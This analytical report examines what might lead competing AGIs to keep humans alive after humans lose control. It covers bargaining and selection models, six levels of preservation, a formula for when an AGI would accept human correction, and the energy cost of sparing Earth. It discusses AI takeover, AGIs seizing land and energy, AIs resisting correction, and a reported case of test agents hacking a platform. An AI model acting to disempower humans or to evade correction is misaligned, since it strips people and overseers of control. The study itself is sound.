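# Incentives for Competing AGIs to Preserve Humans

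## The question and the terms it uses

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans do. A superintelligence is far better than humans at all of that work. Most writing on the dangers of such systems is about how humans could keep control of them. A smaller literature is relevant to the case where humans have already lost control and many AGIs, with different goals or owners, compete for resources. The question in this report is what would lead those AGIs to keep humans alive and well.

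In this scenario, humans still hold title to most of the land. They need fields, fresh water, sunlight for crops and breathable air. AGIs need electricity, chips and somewhere to shed heat, and a wheat field is also a good site for solar panels. For most of history, the powerful had reason to support other humans because only humans could plough, write contracts or fight wars. Here AGIs do all of that better and more cheaply, and human title to the land has force only to the extent that AGIs choose to honor it.

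Humans can lose out in such a world without anyone wishing them harm. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that an AI able to outbid humans for land, energy and materials leaves them with less even if it never starts a war. Mohseni gives the example of the United States, which lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Humans could also lose control gradually. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, including the influence they have by voting and buying.

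Nobody has observed competing AGIs, so the evidence is mostly theory (models of bargaining and evolution, physical estimates, and philosophical argument). There are also a few experiments on present-day AI agents, but these agents are far from being independent AGIs.

### Cost, motive and timing

This report uses "preservation" for every level of keeping humans, from storing a record of them to giving them good lives and the power to correct the AGIs. The subject splits into three questions.

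An AGI's incentive to preserve humans depends partly on what it would have to give up. If it leaves humans a share of its land and energy, it loses the use of that share for as long as humans last, and it may also lose time early on if it has to build around them. The size of the loss depends on the level of preservation and on when the loss occurs.

Another question is why any AGI would give up resources to preserve humans. It might need something humans supply, or fear a penalty from humans or from other AGIs. It might also value how humans fare, and give something up for them without expecting anything back. That last motive is care, which is one part of alignment, the degree to which an AI system acts for what humans want or need. An AGI with none of these motives has no reason to spare humans even a millionth of its energy. A rich enough civilisation of AGIs may well be able to keep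 humans with a very small share of its resources, as people often say, but Mohseni replies that growth reduces this share without giving an AI that does not care about humans any reason to provide it.

The remaining question is when the arrangement must be built and how long it must be maintained. Humans have leverage today, meaning things they can withhold from AI systems or inflict on them if no agreement is reached, but they would have much less in a world of AGIs. A party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. Mohseni therefore argues that any commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise impossible to break later or very harmful to whoever breaks it, has the best chance if people build it while they still have leverage. Other parts of the arrangement cannot be finished early. Someone must keep penalising AGIs that take what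 others leave for humans, even after five hundred years, and in that time the aims of AI systems and institutions can shift without anyone intending it (value drift).

### One dominant AGI or many

Much of the older worry about AI concerns a single system that improves itself, with each improvement making the next one easier, until no other system or government can resist it. How humans fare then depends almost entirely on that system's goals. They may do very well if its makers aligned it well, but otherwise no one could protect them from it.

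In the other scenario, no system gets that far ahead, either because gains in intelligence bring diminishing returns or because the leading developers stay close together. The result is many AGIs that trade, threaten each other and form alliances. One may well be stronger than any other, but it still has to contend with all the others acting together, which is much harder than beating any one of them. This situation may not last, since one AGI could eventually win or several could merge.

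Competition of this kind can protect humans. Suppose one AGI plans to seize a country's farmland. Its rivals may object, less for the farmers' sake than because the seizure would make the first AGI stronger and set a precedent against property rights that they also rely on. But the rivals could instead agree to divide the land among themselves, as Prussia, Austria and Russia divided Poland in the eighteenth century to keep the balance of power between them. A balance among AGIs protects humans only if the AGIs treat humans as a party to it, or at least treat an attack on humans as a threat to themselves.

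Competition also puts generous AGIs at a disadvantage. An AGI that sets aside land and power for humans has less left for factories, defences and copies of itself, so a rival that sets nothing aside can outgrow it. A single dominant AGI has no such rival, so it could choose how generous to be and for how long.

Preserving humans puts an AGI at less of a disadvantage if its competitors share the burden. A shop that closes alone on Sunday loses trade to the shop next door, but a law that closes every shop prevents this. AGIs that all want humans to survive, even mildly, could agree on a similar rule. An AGI that wants growth and resources for their own sake would not want to join, so the others would have to compel it or carry the burden without it.

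### Repeated games, disagreement points and selection

Three ideas from game theory and biology do most of the work in arguments about these AGIs, and all of them have homely versions.

In a repeated game the same parties meet again and again, and each can respond to what the other did before. Take a mechanic with a regular customer. Honest work brings the mechanic $100 of profit a month. An invented repair would bring $300 once, after which the customer would find out and never come back. The choice depends on the discount factor, *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a dollar due next month. It takes in impatience and also the chance that next month never comes, because the customer might move away. Honest profit, this month and every month after, is worth

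100 + 100*d* + 100*d*² + … = 100 / (1 − *d*).

Honesty pays when this comes to at least $300, which requires *d* to be at least two thirds. If the customer brings in only $10 a month, *d* has to be about 0.97, and if the customer brings in nothing, no amount of patience is enough. AGIs might be very patient, since they need not age or die. That would help sustain cooperation among AGIs that have something to offer one another, but patience by itself does not help humans who have nothing left to sell and no way to punish a cheat.

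The disagreement point is what each party ends up with if bargaining fails. A grocer in a small town clears $40,000 a year until a supermarket chain opens across the road and takes most of the customers. The chain then offers the grocer a job. Turning it down does not bring the $40,000 back. It leaves the grocer with a failing shop that makes $15,000, and this is the grocer's disagreement point. Say the grocer's skill is worth $35,000 to the chain, and the chain gains nothing if the talks fail. Any wage *w* between the two figures leaves both sides better off than no deal. The standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, picks the wage that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

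(*w* − 15,000) × (35,000 − *w*).

The wage is $25,000, halfway between the two figures. Later versions of the theory give more weight to the side with more bargaining power, and if the chain has nine tenths of the weight, the wage drops to $17,000. In either case, the grocer signs willingly but is poorer than before the chain arrived.

The same gap is central to Mohseni's model, which measures outcomes for humans against the pre-AI baseline, meaning how well off they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees humans only the disagreement point, which is what they would have if bargaining broke down. That can be well below the baseline if humans would lose land or energy they now have. A deal between humans and AGIs could therefore be peaceful and acceptable to both and still leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed. Leverage improves humans' position because it makes a breakdown worse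 for the AGIs too.

In Mohseni's sense of the word, humans and AGIs can bargain without discussing anything. Bargaining requires only that the two sides can want different things, that each can affect how the other fares, and that the division between them depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating. An AGI that pays for electricity because stealing it would be more trouble is bargaining in this sense. The second condition is the weak one, because humans may lose the ability to affect how AGIs fare.

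Selection can change which variants are common without any deal or foresight. If a lawn is mown every week for years, the dandelions left in it will be the ones that flower close to the ground, because the taller ones are cut before they can seed. AI systems also come in variants, which developers copy, modify and retire. Suppose two variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and the only difference between them is that one gives 1 per cent of its holdings to humans in every round of growth. After 100 rounds that variant is about 37 per cent of the size of the other, and after 500 rounds it is below 1 per cent, even though nobody has attacked it and neither variant's goals have changed.

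That arithmetic assumes that variants which keep more for themselves spread faster. Mohseni's model makes the same assumption, and the paper states it openly. Whether it holds depends on the environment. Short dandelions win on a lawn because of the mower, and tall ones may do better in a garden without one. Likewise, if developers retire the AI systems that neglect humans, or customers leave them, neglect becomes a disadvantage. Mohseni counts both as sanctions. They work only while whoever imposes them can still detect the neglect and has the power to act on it.

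### Where things stand in December 2026

No economy of independent AGIs exists yet, but companies do run AI agents in large teams. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, a lead agent and 999 helpers took 28.7 hours to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Martin, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). People chose the goal, each agent worked on an isolated machine without internet access, and software checked every command before it ran, so the team was closer to one firm's workforce than to a thousand competitors. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as "in their infancy" and reports that agents have trouble treating each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. Agents can already move money and negotiate terms, but US law cannot hold them responsible when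 something goes wrong (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expected that, on the current course, a vast economy of agents would emerge without anyone planning it and be closely entangled with the human one. Human control already has gaps. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

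In November 2026, people who build AI systems argued in public over whether humans should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, had said in a Harvard lecture in October that much of the industry considers it inevitable that AI will displace humans in running society. He opposed this outcome and denied that it was inevitable. His essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), came out on 18 November. A week earlier, Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) had quoted an employee of a large AI company who could see no outcome other than permanent human disempowerment, but still thought it much better than everyone dying.

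The argument reached the heads of the companies on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had favoured turning life-critical decisions over to AI, but thought people would want to stay in charge in many other cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had both spoken in favour of human control.

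Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wants to surrender human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI doing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its reporting. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's own writing and plainer statements by other Anthropic leaders can fairly be read as supporting a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that Amodei has been consistent in public but complains that no company has a workable alternative to letting AI take charge, apart from not building superintelligence.

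Most of the people in this dispute imagined a single AI in charge. Williams defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give control to "some sort of all-powerful AI", and Teslo writes of a benevolent AI God. Ball came closest to considering competing AIs when he conceded at Harvard that he could turn out to be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones, many basic tenets of liberalism might have to go.

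## What counts as preserving humans

An AGI could keep a promise to preserve humans in a way that nearly every human would call a betrayal. For example, it might store everyone's DNA and a copy of the internet, then build solar farms over the cities. Any claim that AGIs will preserve humans therefore needs to specify the level of preservation.

### Six levels

At the lowest level, AGIs keep a record with enough genetic data and human culture to later grow human beings and teach them a human language and way of life. No humans need to be alive in the meantime. The record counts as preserving humans only if it is complete enough for this purpose and some AGI keeps the means to use it.

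At the next level, AGIs scan the brains of particular people in enough detail to reproduce their memories and character, and hold the results as software. A scan thinks and talks while it is running, but nothing happens to the person while the scan is only stored as a file. In the discussion under *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) objected to a reader's proposal to archive AIs that might be dangerous and treat them fairly later. Barnett asked readers to imagine that aliens had made them in a laboratory and would freeze them if they ever disobeyed, with a vague promise of revival. The aliens might never keep the promise, and a frozen person can't act on anything they care about. Both objections would also apply if AGIs put people into storage.

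At the next step up, AGIs keep a small population alive, perhaps a few thousand people on a reserve, which is enough to reproduce for many generations. Human bodies and families continue, but almost everyone now alive dies.

AGIs could instead let everyone now alive stay on Earth. They would kill nobody, move nobody, and keep the air, water and farmland fit for people, while doing as they like elsewhere. People could still be poor and ill at this level of preservation.

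A more demanding standard is that human lives be at least as good as they were before AI. Humans can meet it with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because it compares them with their own past and not with the AGIs. But Mohseni notes that the average life can meet this standard while most people's lives fall below it, for instance if a small group does very well by controlling the chips that AI depends on.

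At the highest level, humans live that well and can also correct or overrule the AGIs, making lasting changes to what the AGIs do even when this goes against their plans. A complaints office that AGIs can ignore does not qualify. Controlling one AGI does not qualify either if its rivals can carry on regardless.

This order is rough. Scanning all eight billion people would save more individuals than keeping a few thousand on a reserve, but someone who thinks a scan is merely a copy would say it saves nobody.

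### Rebuilding humanity after everyone has died

Nesov (2025) describes a bare minimum of preservation in a reply to a reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A stingy enough superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity when convenient. It would make new people from genetic data, place them in a society of AGIs pretending to be human, and restore the culture from internet archives. Nesov accepts that this kills everyone now living, but holds that it preserves "the future of humanity". The essay uses that phrase for the later developments and minds that originate in present-day civilisation. In the distant future, these may include no biological humans.

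If AGIs killed everyone alive and later produced new humans, someone who mainly wants the species to continue, or wants there to be human music in a million years, could accept this as preservation. A woman of forty with two children would not, because she and her children would have been killed and replaced by strangers. AGIs could instead look after everyone now alive in great comfort but allow no more births. Humanity would then be gone in little more than a century, unless the AGIs also stopped people ageing. A promise to preserve humans has to cover both the people alive today and those who would come after them.

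Scans are harder to judge, because it is unclear whether a restored person is the original. Readers of Nesov's essay argued about this in discussing cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. One reader cared only about the continuation of first-person experience, and thought a restored version would be more like a twin brother who had split off unusually late. The reply was that a person is lost only when too little structure survives in the frozen brain for a superintelligence to reconstruct the mind. The first reader conceded that nobody understands the matter well enough to be confident. It is hard to see what experiment would help, since a good copy would insist it was the original whether or not it was. If AGIs offered humans only scanning, people would have to risk their lives without knowing whether the restored person would be them.

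### Humans as the domesticated species

Domesticated animals raise a different difficulty, because they survive on terms that humans set. Biologists class domestication as a mutualism (a relationship that benefits both species) in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. Mohseni discusses it because very unequal partners in nature often stay together for a long time, which might seem encouraging for humans. Mohseni finds that they do so for one of two reasons. Sometimes the stronger partner still needs the weaker one, as most complex cells need their mitochondria, which supply their energy. That need can end, as it did for the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*, which lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way of doing the essential work. In other cases the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction, so the weaker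 one survives on the stronger one's terms, as humans would among AGIs.

Domestication has greatly increased the numbers of some animals, and dogs now vastly outnumber wolves. But breeders chose which dogs had puppies, and they gave some breeds faces so flat that the dogs struggle to breathe. If AGIs controlled human reproduction, humans would still count as a living population and might be healthy and comfortable, but they would lack the say most people had before AI in whether and with whom to have children. Over enough generations, AGIs could also breed humans to be smaller, calmer and easier to keep, and it would then be doubtful that the AGIs had preserved the same kind of creature.

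Limiting the human population need not amount to domestication. As Barnett points out, a population that grows by 1 per cent a year multiplies more than 10⁴³ times in 10,000 years, so a human population living on any fixed share of resources must eventually stop growing. Humans who agree on the limit among themselves still govern their own reproduction, unlike humans whose keepers set the limit and choose who has children.

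An AGI that ran people as software would have far more control over them than any breeder has over dogs. Nesov's follow-up essay, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025), argues that such people could still make their own decisions. People already make decisions even though the laws of physics carry out everything they do. Similarly, a computer that altered a step of a program would be running a different program. Nesov admits that people are less self-contained than programs, because outside influences can steer the same person down very different paths. The essay therefore proposes considering many lives the person might have led without anyone rewriting their brain or expertly manipulating them. A decision counts as the person's own if it is what they would decide across those lives.

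One reader replied that people would lose their agency more ordinarily, by deferring to AI until skills such as resisting short-term urges withered. Even if Nesov is right, people can run their own lives without any power over the AGIs. In the thread under the earlier essay, Nesov expects the hosts to make humans harmless, perhaps by denying them direct access to the physical world.

### Nesov's case for comfortable disempowerment

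Nesov thinks that if companies build AGI soon, humans will probably survive and live as well as anyone can on a tiny share of the available matter and energy, but will never get a larger share.

The argument starts from the premise that AIs value human welfare slightly. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then try to align them, with some success. The resulting AIs might care about humans roughly as much as humans would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want the octopuses to die out or suffer if sparing them was safe and required almost no sacrifice.

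Nesov also assumes that mature superintelligences have no use for humans, which removes a common reason for treating others badly. Factory-farmed animals, for example, suffer as a side effect of being useful to farmers. But the assumption also removes a reason to keep humans, just as *Monocercomonoides* lost a mitochondrion it had no use for. Whether humans are preserved then depends entirely on the slight endorsement.

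The last premise is that preserving humans would take very few resources. Nesov observes that the species now at risk of extinction are those that are hard to preserve, because people do not notice the harm, cannot coordinate to stop it, or would have to put up with damage from the animals. A superintelligence with an overwhelming advantage would have none of these problems. It could make human life excellent with the resources it set aside, but there is a limit to how far it could stretch them, and any extra matter for humans would come out of its own share. Nesov therefore sees the small size of humanity's share as the one lasting harm, because it limits how far human minds can grow and, in the very distant future, how long they can last.

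When a reader asked whether this was the default expectation, Nesov said yes and put extinction at perhaps 20 per cent. Nesov gave a 2 per cent chance that humans obtain a significant part of the reachable universe and a 1 per cent chance of a future that goes badly against what humans would have wanted. That leaves about 77 per cent for comfortable disempowerment. Nesov's estimates are guesses and aren't based on a model.

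Several readers disputed the inference that AGIs would preserve humans because doing so would take few resources. One borrowed an analogy from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. To AGIs that surround the sun with solar collectors, the sunlight Earth needs would be like a few dollars to a billionaire, yet billionaires do not give a few dollars to everyone who wants them. Nesov answered that billionaires face more good causes than they can afford, whereas humanity as a whole is one conspicuous cause. The reader wondered whether humanity would seem any more important to a superintelligence than a single person does to a billionaire. Nesov conceded that the argument fails unless AIs find humanity important enough, and that needing few resources "only helps up to a point".

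Another reader called the balance fragile because AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. The range in between is probably wider than this suggests. When keeping humans alive takes few resources, AIs need to care about them very little to do it, but they would share power only if they ranked human wishes somewhere near their own. The objection is stronger for the early years, when keeping humans alive still takes significant resources. One reader suggested that a superintelligence in a hurry might convert the whole biosphere into computing hardware before it had developed a way to scan people. Nesov answered that humanity could be restarted from genetic data. This supports the claim that humanity survives, but it gives up on comfortable lives for everyone now alive and preserves only a record.

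Competition makes the slight endorsement harder to rely on. Nesov expects it to last if the AIs are competent and coordinated enough to prevent value drift among themselves and their descendants, and rival AGIs may not be. Even if it lasts, AGIs decide what humans get from it. One reader argued that humans would continue to exist if AIs devoted as much of their resources to them as people devote to endangered species and historical objects. The sceptic agreed, but replied that "we don't get to choose what existence means", and it might mean storage space for a brain scan.

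### Comfort and the power of correction

Barnett is less worried about humans having little power. The philosopher Leonard Dung has argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Commenting on Dung's paper under Leong's post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), Barnett objected that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1 per cent of world income but have a high standard of living, and AIs generally treat them well. In the other, AIs keep humans poor and oppressed. Barnett would accept the first and considers it more or less the default. Dung replied that he had mainly meant oppression or extinction.

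Barnett later explained that he expects AIs to leave humans in peace because harming humans becomes less worthwhile as they lose influence, even though it also becomes easier. His example is hunter-gatherers, who almost never obstruct anyone's plans today, so hardly anyone has a reason to work against them. If they ran the major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason. Barnett acknowledges that people kill wild animals they have no quarrel with by clearing forests, but he argues that humans differ from wild animals because they can negotiate, keep agreements, and perhaps enhance their own abilities. The hunter-gatherer example is still awkward for his argument, because farmers and states took most of the land that hunter-gatherers once used.

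Mohseni restates Barnett's point as the claim that humans who care only about consumption can be satisfied with few resources, so an AI whose own goal needs only limited resources has little reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees. But humans may also want to be able to correct the AI, which extra food and energy would not let them do.

A short calculation shows the difference. Suppose an AGI gives weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal, which is worth *g* to it. Humans give weight *c* to control in their own welfare. Each unit of control they hold brings a probability *ρ* that they will correct the AGI, which then loses what its goal was worth. Letting humans have a little more control costs the AGI (1 − α)*ρg* for each unit and gains it α*c*, because it cares somewhat about what humans want. It will accept correction only if the gain is at least as large as the cost, which means

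α ≥ *ρg* / (*ρg* + *c*).

Suppose *g* is 1 and *c* is 0.2. If humans with full control would correct the AGI one time in ten, α must be at least a third. If they would correct it six times in ten, α must be at least three quarters. As Mohseni stresses, the exact figures depend on the units used to measure the two kinds of welfare. But whatever the units, the better human oversight works, the more an AGI must care about humans to accept it. This requirement holds even for an AGI that already has all the resources it could use.

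Mohseni's result applies when the AGI has nearly all the bargaining power and no gain in consumption can make up for losing all control. People disagree about the second condition. Barnett wrote that a comfortable retirement would make the creation of AI agents worthwhile for him personally, and anyone who shares that view can do without the power of correction. A reader replied that people also want freedom and autonomy, and might find themselves in an artificial paradise "inside a golden cage we can never escape". Even people who care only about comfort have a practical reason to want control, because without the power of correction they could not stop the AGIs from later deciding to provide less comfort.

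| Level | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic and cultural record | The possibility of human life and culture in future | Everyone now alive, and any assurance that AGIs will use the record |
| People as software | Memories and character, and a continuing life if the scan runs | Human bodies, independence from the host, and perhaps the original person |
| Small living population | Human bodies, families and descendants | Almost everyone now alive, and control over reproduction |
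| Everyone now alive left on Earth | Present people and a habitable planet | A good standard of living, and future generations if AGIs prevent births |
| Lives at least as good as before AI | Welfare, measured against the human past | A large share of new wealth, and power over the AGIs |
| Power to correct or overrule AGIs | Good lives and the means to defend them | Protection from humans' own mistakes and from misuse by whichever humans hold the power |

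## What it costs to preserve humans, and when the cost is highest

Preserving humans has two costs for AGIs. The standing cost is the share of sunlight they leave for humans. People who expect AGIs to spare humans often argue that the solar system is large enough for AGIs to leave this share, since nearly all of the Sun's light misses Earth. The delay cost is the growth an AGI loses early on by waiting for humans or building around them. It is harder to calculate than the standing cost, but it matters more.

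### The sunlight Earth needs

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *R* of about 6,400 kilometres. By the time sunlight gets here, it has spread over a sphere whose radius *D* is about 150 million kilometres. Earth's share of the light is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

π*R*² / 4π*D*² = ¼ (*R*/*D*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than 8,000 times the roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts that human civilisation uses. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky uses the same fraction to compare Earth's sunlight to a few dollars from a billionaire.

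Human bodies need far less energy. A person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same figure. If AGIs grew all human food indoors and spent a thousand times as much energy on it as people got from eating it, they would use only about two parts in a trillion of the Sun's output. Most of the light that reaches Earth keeps the planet warm and its wild plants alive, so AGIs could keep people alive in shelters with much less energy than they would give up to keep Earth as it is.

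### Letting the light through

An AGI that wanted most of the Sun's power would probably build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to make one by taking Mercury apart and placing the collectors at roughly Mercury's distance from the Sun. Such a swarm would leave Earth dark and frozen unless its builder let some light through.

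A simple hole would not do. Collectors that close to the Sun go round it in 88 days while Earth takes a year, so any fixed gap between them would soon drift out of line with Earth. One apparent solution is to keep all the collectors away from the plane of Earth's orbit. The line from the Sun to Earth sweeps out a full circle in that plane every year, so the collectors would have to leave a complete ring free. From the Sun, Earth looks 2*R*/*D* radians wide, or about 0.005 degrees. On a sphere of radius *r*, a ring of that width takes up

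(2π*r* × *r* × 2*R*/*D*) / 4π*r*² = *R*/*D* ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

of the surface. This is one part in about 23,000, nearly 100,000 times Earth's share of the light.

The arithmetic would be right if the Sun were a single point of light, but the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. The rays that reach Earth come from the Sun's whole face, and at Mercury's distance they still fill a column about 860,000 kilometres across. Through a ring only 0.005 degrees wide, only a thin strip of the Sun would be visible from Earth, which would get less than 1 per cent of its normal light. To let all of Earth's normal light through, the ring would have to take up about 0.7 per cent of the sphere.

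A permanent ring is even harder to maintain because the plane of any orbit around the Sun passes through the Sun's centre. A collector on a tilted orbit therefore crosses Earth's plane twice each time around. Only collectors that do not orbit freely could stay out of the ring, such as sheets of foil thin enough for the pressure of sunlight to hold them up against the Sun's gravity.

A better method is to turn each collector edge-on while it passes between the Sun and Earth. At any moment, the sunlight bound for Earth passes through about one part in 73,000 of a sphere at Mercury's distance. Much of the light that gets through this opening would miss Earth, and collectors further out could catch it. The unavoidable loss is therefore still one part in 2.2 billion, but an AGI would need a second layer of collectors and a lot of steering to approach it.

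Heat is a separate problem. Collectors that absorb nearly all the Sun's light must eventually re-emit that energy as infrared radiation. If they radiated it evenly outwards, Earth would receive about as much energy from them as it now gets from the Sun, on top of the sunlight the AGI let through. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the collectors would cook Earth unless the AGI aimed their infrared carefully.

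Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, modelled a sphere of solar cells around the Sun and found that life on Earth could continue only if the sphere lay beyond Earth's orbit. Even then, Earth would warm because the sphere would send some heat back inwards. Peters's workable design is a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It turns 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity and warms Earth by less than 3°C, but it needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, equal to about 40 per cent of Mercury's mass. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that their swarm would turn a third of the Sun's output into useful power, so an AGI that chose Peters's design to spare Earth would give up almost nine tenths of the power otherwise available. The share of power given up to preserve humans stays tiny only if AGIs are willing and able to direct both the collectors and their heat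 away from Earth.

### While industry is still on Earth

AGIs will begin in data centres, power stations and factories on Earth, and for some time Earth will be nearly all they have. During that time, living things will be a useful store of fuel. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes this point in *But why would the AI kill us?*, estimating from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day. If that holds for the land as a whole, its plants and animals contain several decades' worth of human energy use at today's rate. This would be valuable to an AGI that had just taken over human industry. Once it had covered the land with solar panels, the same fuel would provide less energy than a fortnight of sunlight.

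An AGI could also use the oceans as coolant, letting its computers heat the water until it boiled away. Boiling off all the water would absorb about 3.5 × 10²⁷ joules, equal to around 900 years of the sunlight Earth absorbs but only nine seconds of the Sun's full output.

An AGI that leaves the forests and oceans alone can still make Earth uninhabitable, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Nuclear power, fossil fuels and energy beamed down from space all add heat that Earth must radiate away. Solar panels on the ground add little, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight it intercepts and absorbs the rest, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. A planet's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the warming can be roughly estimated from the added heat. The table starts from today's energy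 use and leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour, most of which would increase the warming.

| Doublings of energy use | Power in watts | Compared with absorbed sunlight | Rough warming from the heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1% | 0.7°C |
| 8 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 4% | 3°C |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 17% | 10°C |
| 12 to 13 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 100% | 50°C |

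The heat from the first six doublings of energy use is thus fairly harmless, but the next six or seven would kill almost everyone. At 1 per cent annual growth, energy use doubles about every 70 years, so twelve or thirteen doublings take roughly 900 years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) reports a similar result from climate models of Earth-like planets, which become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years at that growth rate.

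An economy run by AGIs could grow much faster. An interview published by the research organisation Forethought gives an estimate of about one doubling a year for an economy that builds copies of itself and has free labour, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. At that pace, waste heat would match absorbed sunlight in twelve or thirteen years. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss a case for doubling every week, which would shorten this to about three months. The economist Wim Naudé estimates that growth would reach its thermodynamic limit about 26 years after artificial superintelligence is invented. These are all projections from models, since no economy has ever grown nearly this fast.

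An AGI could stay within the heat limit by stopping after six doublings on Earth and continuing to grow in space, where it can add radiators as it adds machines. It would lose only the extra time each doubling takes there. Suppose an AGI indifferent to humans would have done another six or seven doublings on Earth before leaving. If each doubling takes five days longer in space, sparing Earth delays the AGI by about a month. If each takes eight weeks longer, the delay is about a year. If building is faster in space, there is no delay.

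An AGI may not need much to start building in space. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, the first power source on Mercury is one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material to make more solar collectors, which power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, that half of Mercury is usable, and that it takes five years to turn mined material into working collectors. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years. An industry that had stopped at six doublings would still have about sixty times as much power as humans use now, which should be plenty to deliver the first panels. But the AGI would get no benefit from them for years, and industry that overheats Earth might bring quicker returns.

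### What a delay costs an AGI with no rivals

For an AGI that controls everything and is in no hurry, a year is worth almost nothing. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are continually passing out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth now could eventually reach anything within 16.5 billion light years, a region that holds about 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by one light year every year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so each year of delay loses about

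3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the region, or roughly one part in 5 billion. Even a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02 per cent. Ord points out that a year's wait is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster, or the venture safer, by just one part in 5 billion. An AGI that took a year to spare Earth might gain more than it lost simply by using the time to improve its designs.

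The losses are still enormous in absolute terms. A year's delay loses about three galaxies, so a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or billions of stars. Ord's figures also assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, stays constant. If the expansion did not keep accelerating, the limits would be different and the figures would have to be recalculated.

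The standing cost is tiny compared with this. The reachable region contains somewhere between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so one part in 2.2 billion of a single star's light is less than one part in 10³⁰ of the total. For an AGI that eventually spreads that far, almost all of the cost of preserving humans comes from the early delay.

Published estimates of the total loss from preserving humans depend mostly on the expected length of the delay. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) guesses that keeping people physically alive would slow industrial growth by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. Greenblatt puts the loss well below a billionth of the resources that AIs will ultimately reach, which agrees with Ord's rate. Greenblatt's earlier figure of one part in a million was a deliberately loose upper limit. Replying to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul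 Christiano put the gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. Christiano also expected a delay closer to a month than a year, and thought that people who expect AI to improve extremely fast should think in hours or days. At Ord's rate, a trillionth of the reachable universe becomes unreachable in a little under two days.

Both writers rank damage from rapid industrialization above most other reasons for a high cost. Christiano considers industrial by-products wrecking the climate much more important than a Dyson swarm, and the energy in the biosphere negligible by comparison. Neither supports the one-month guess with a model of how an AGI economy would grow. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative.

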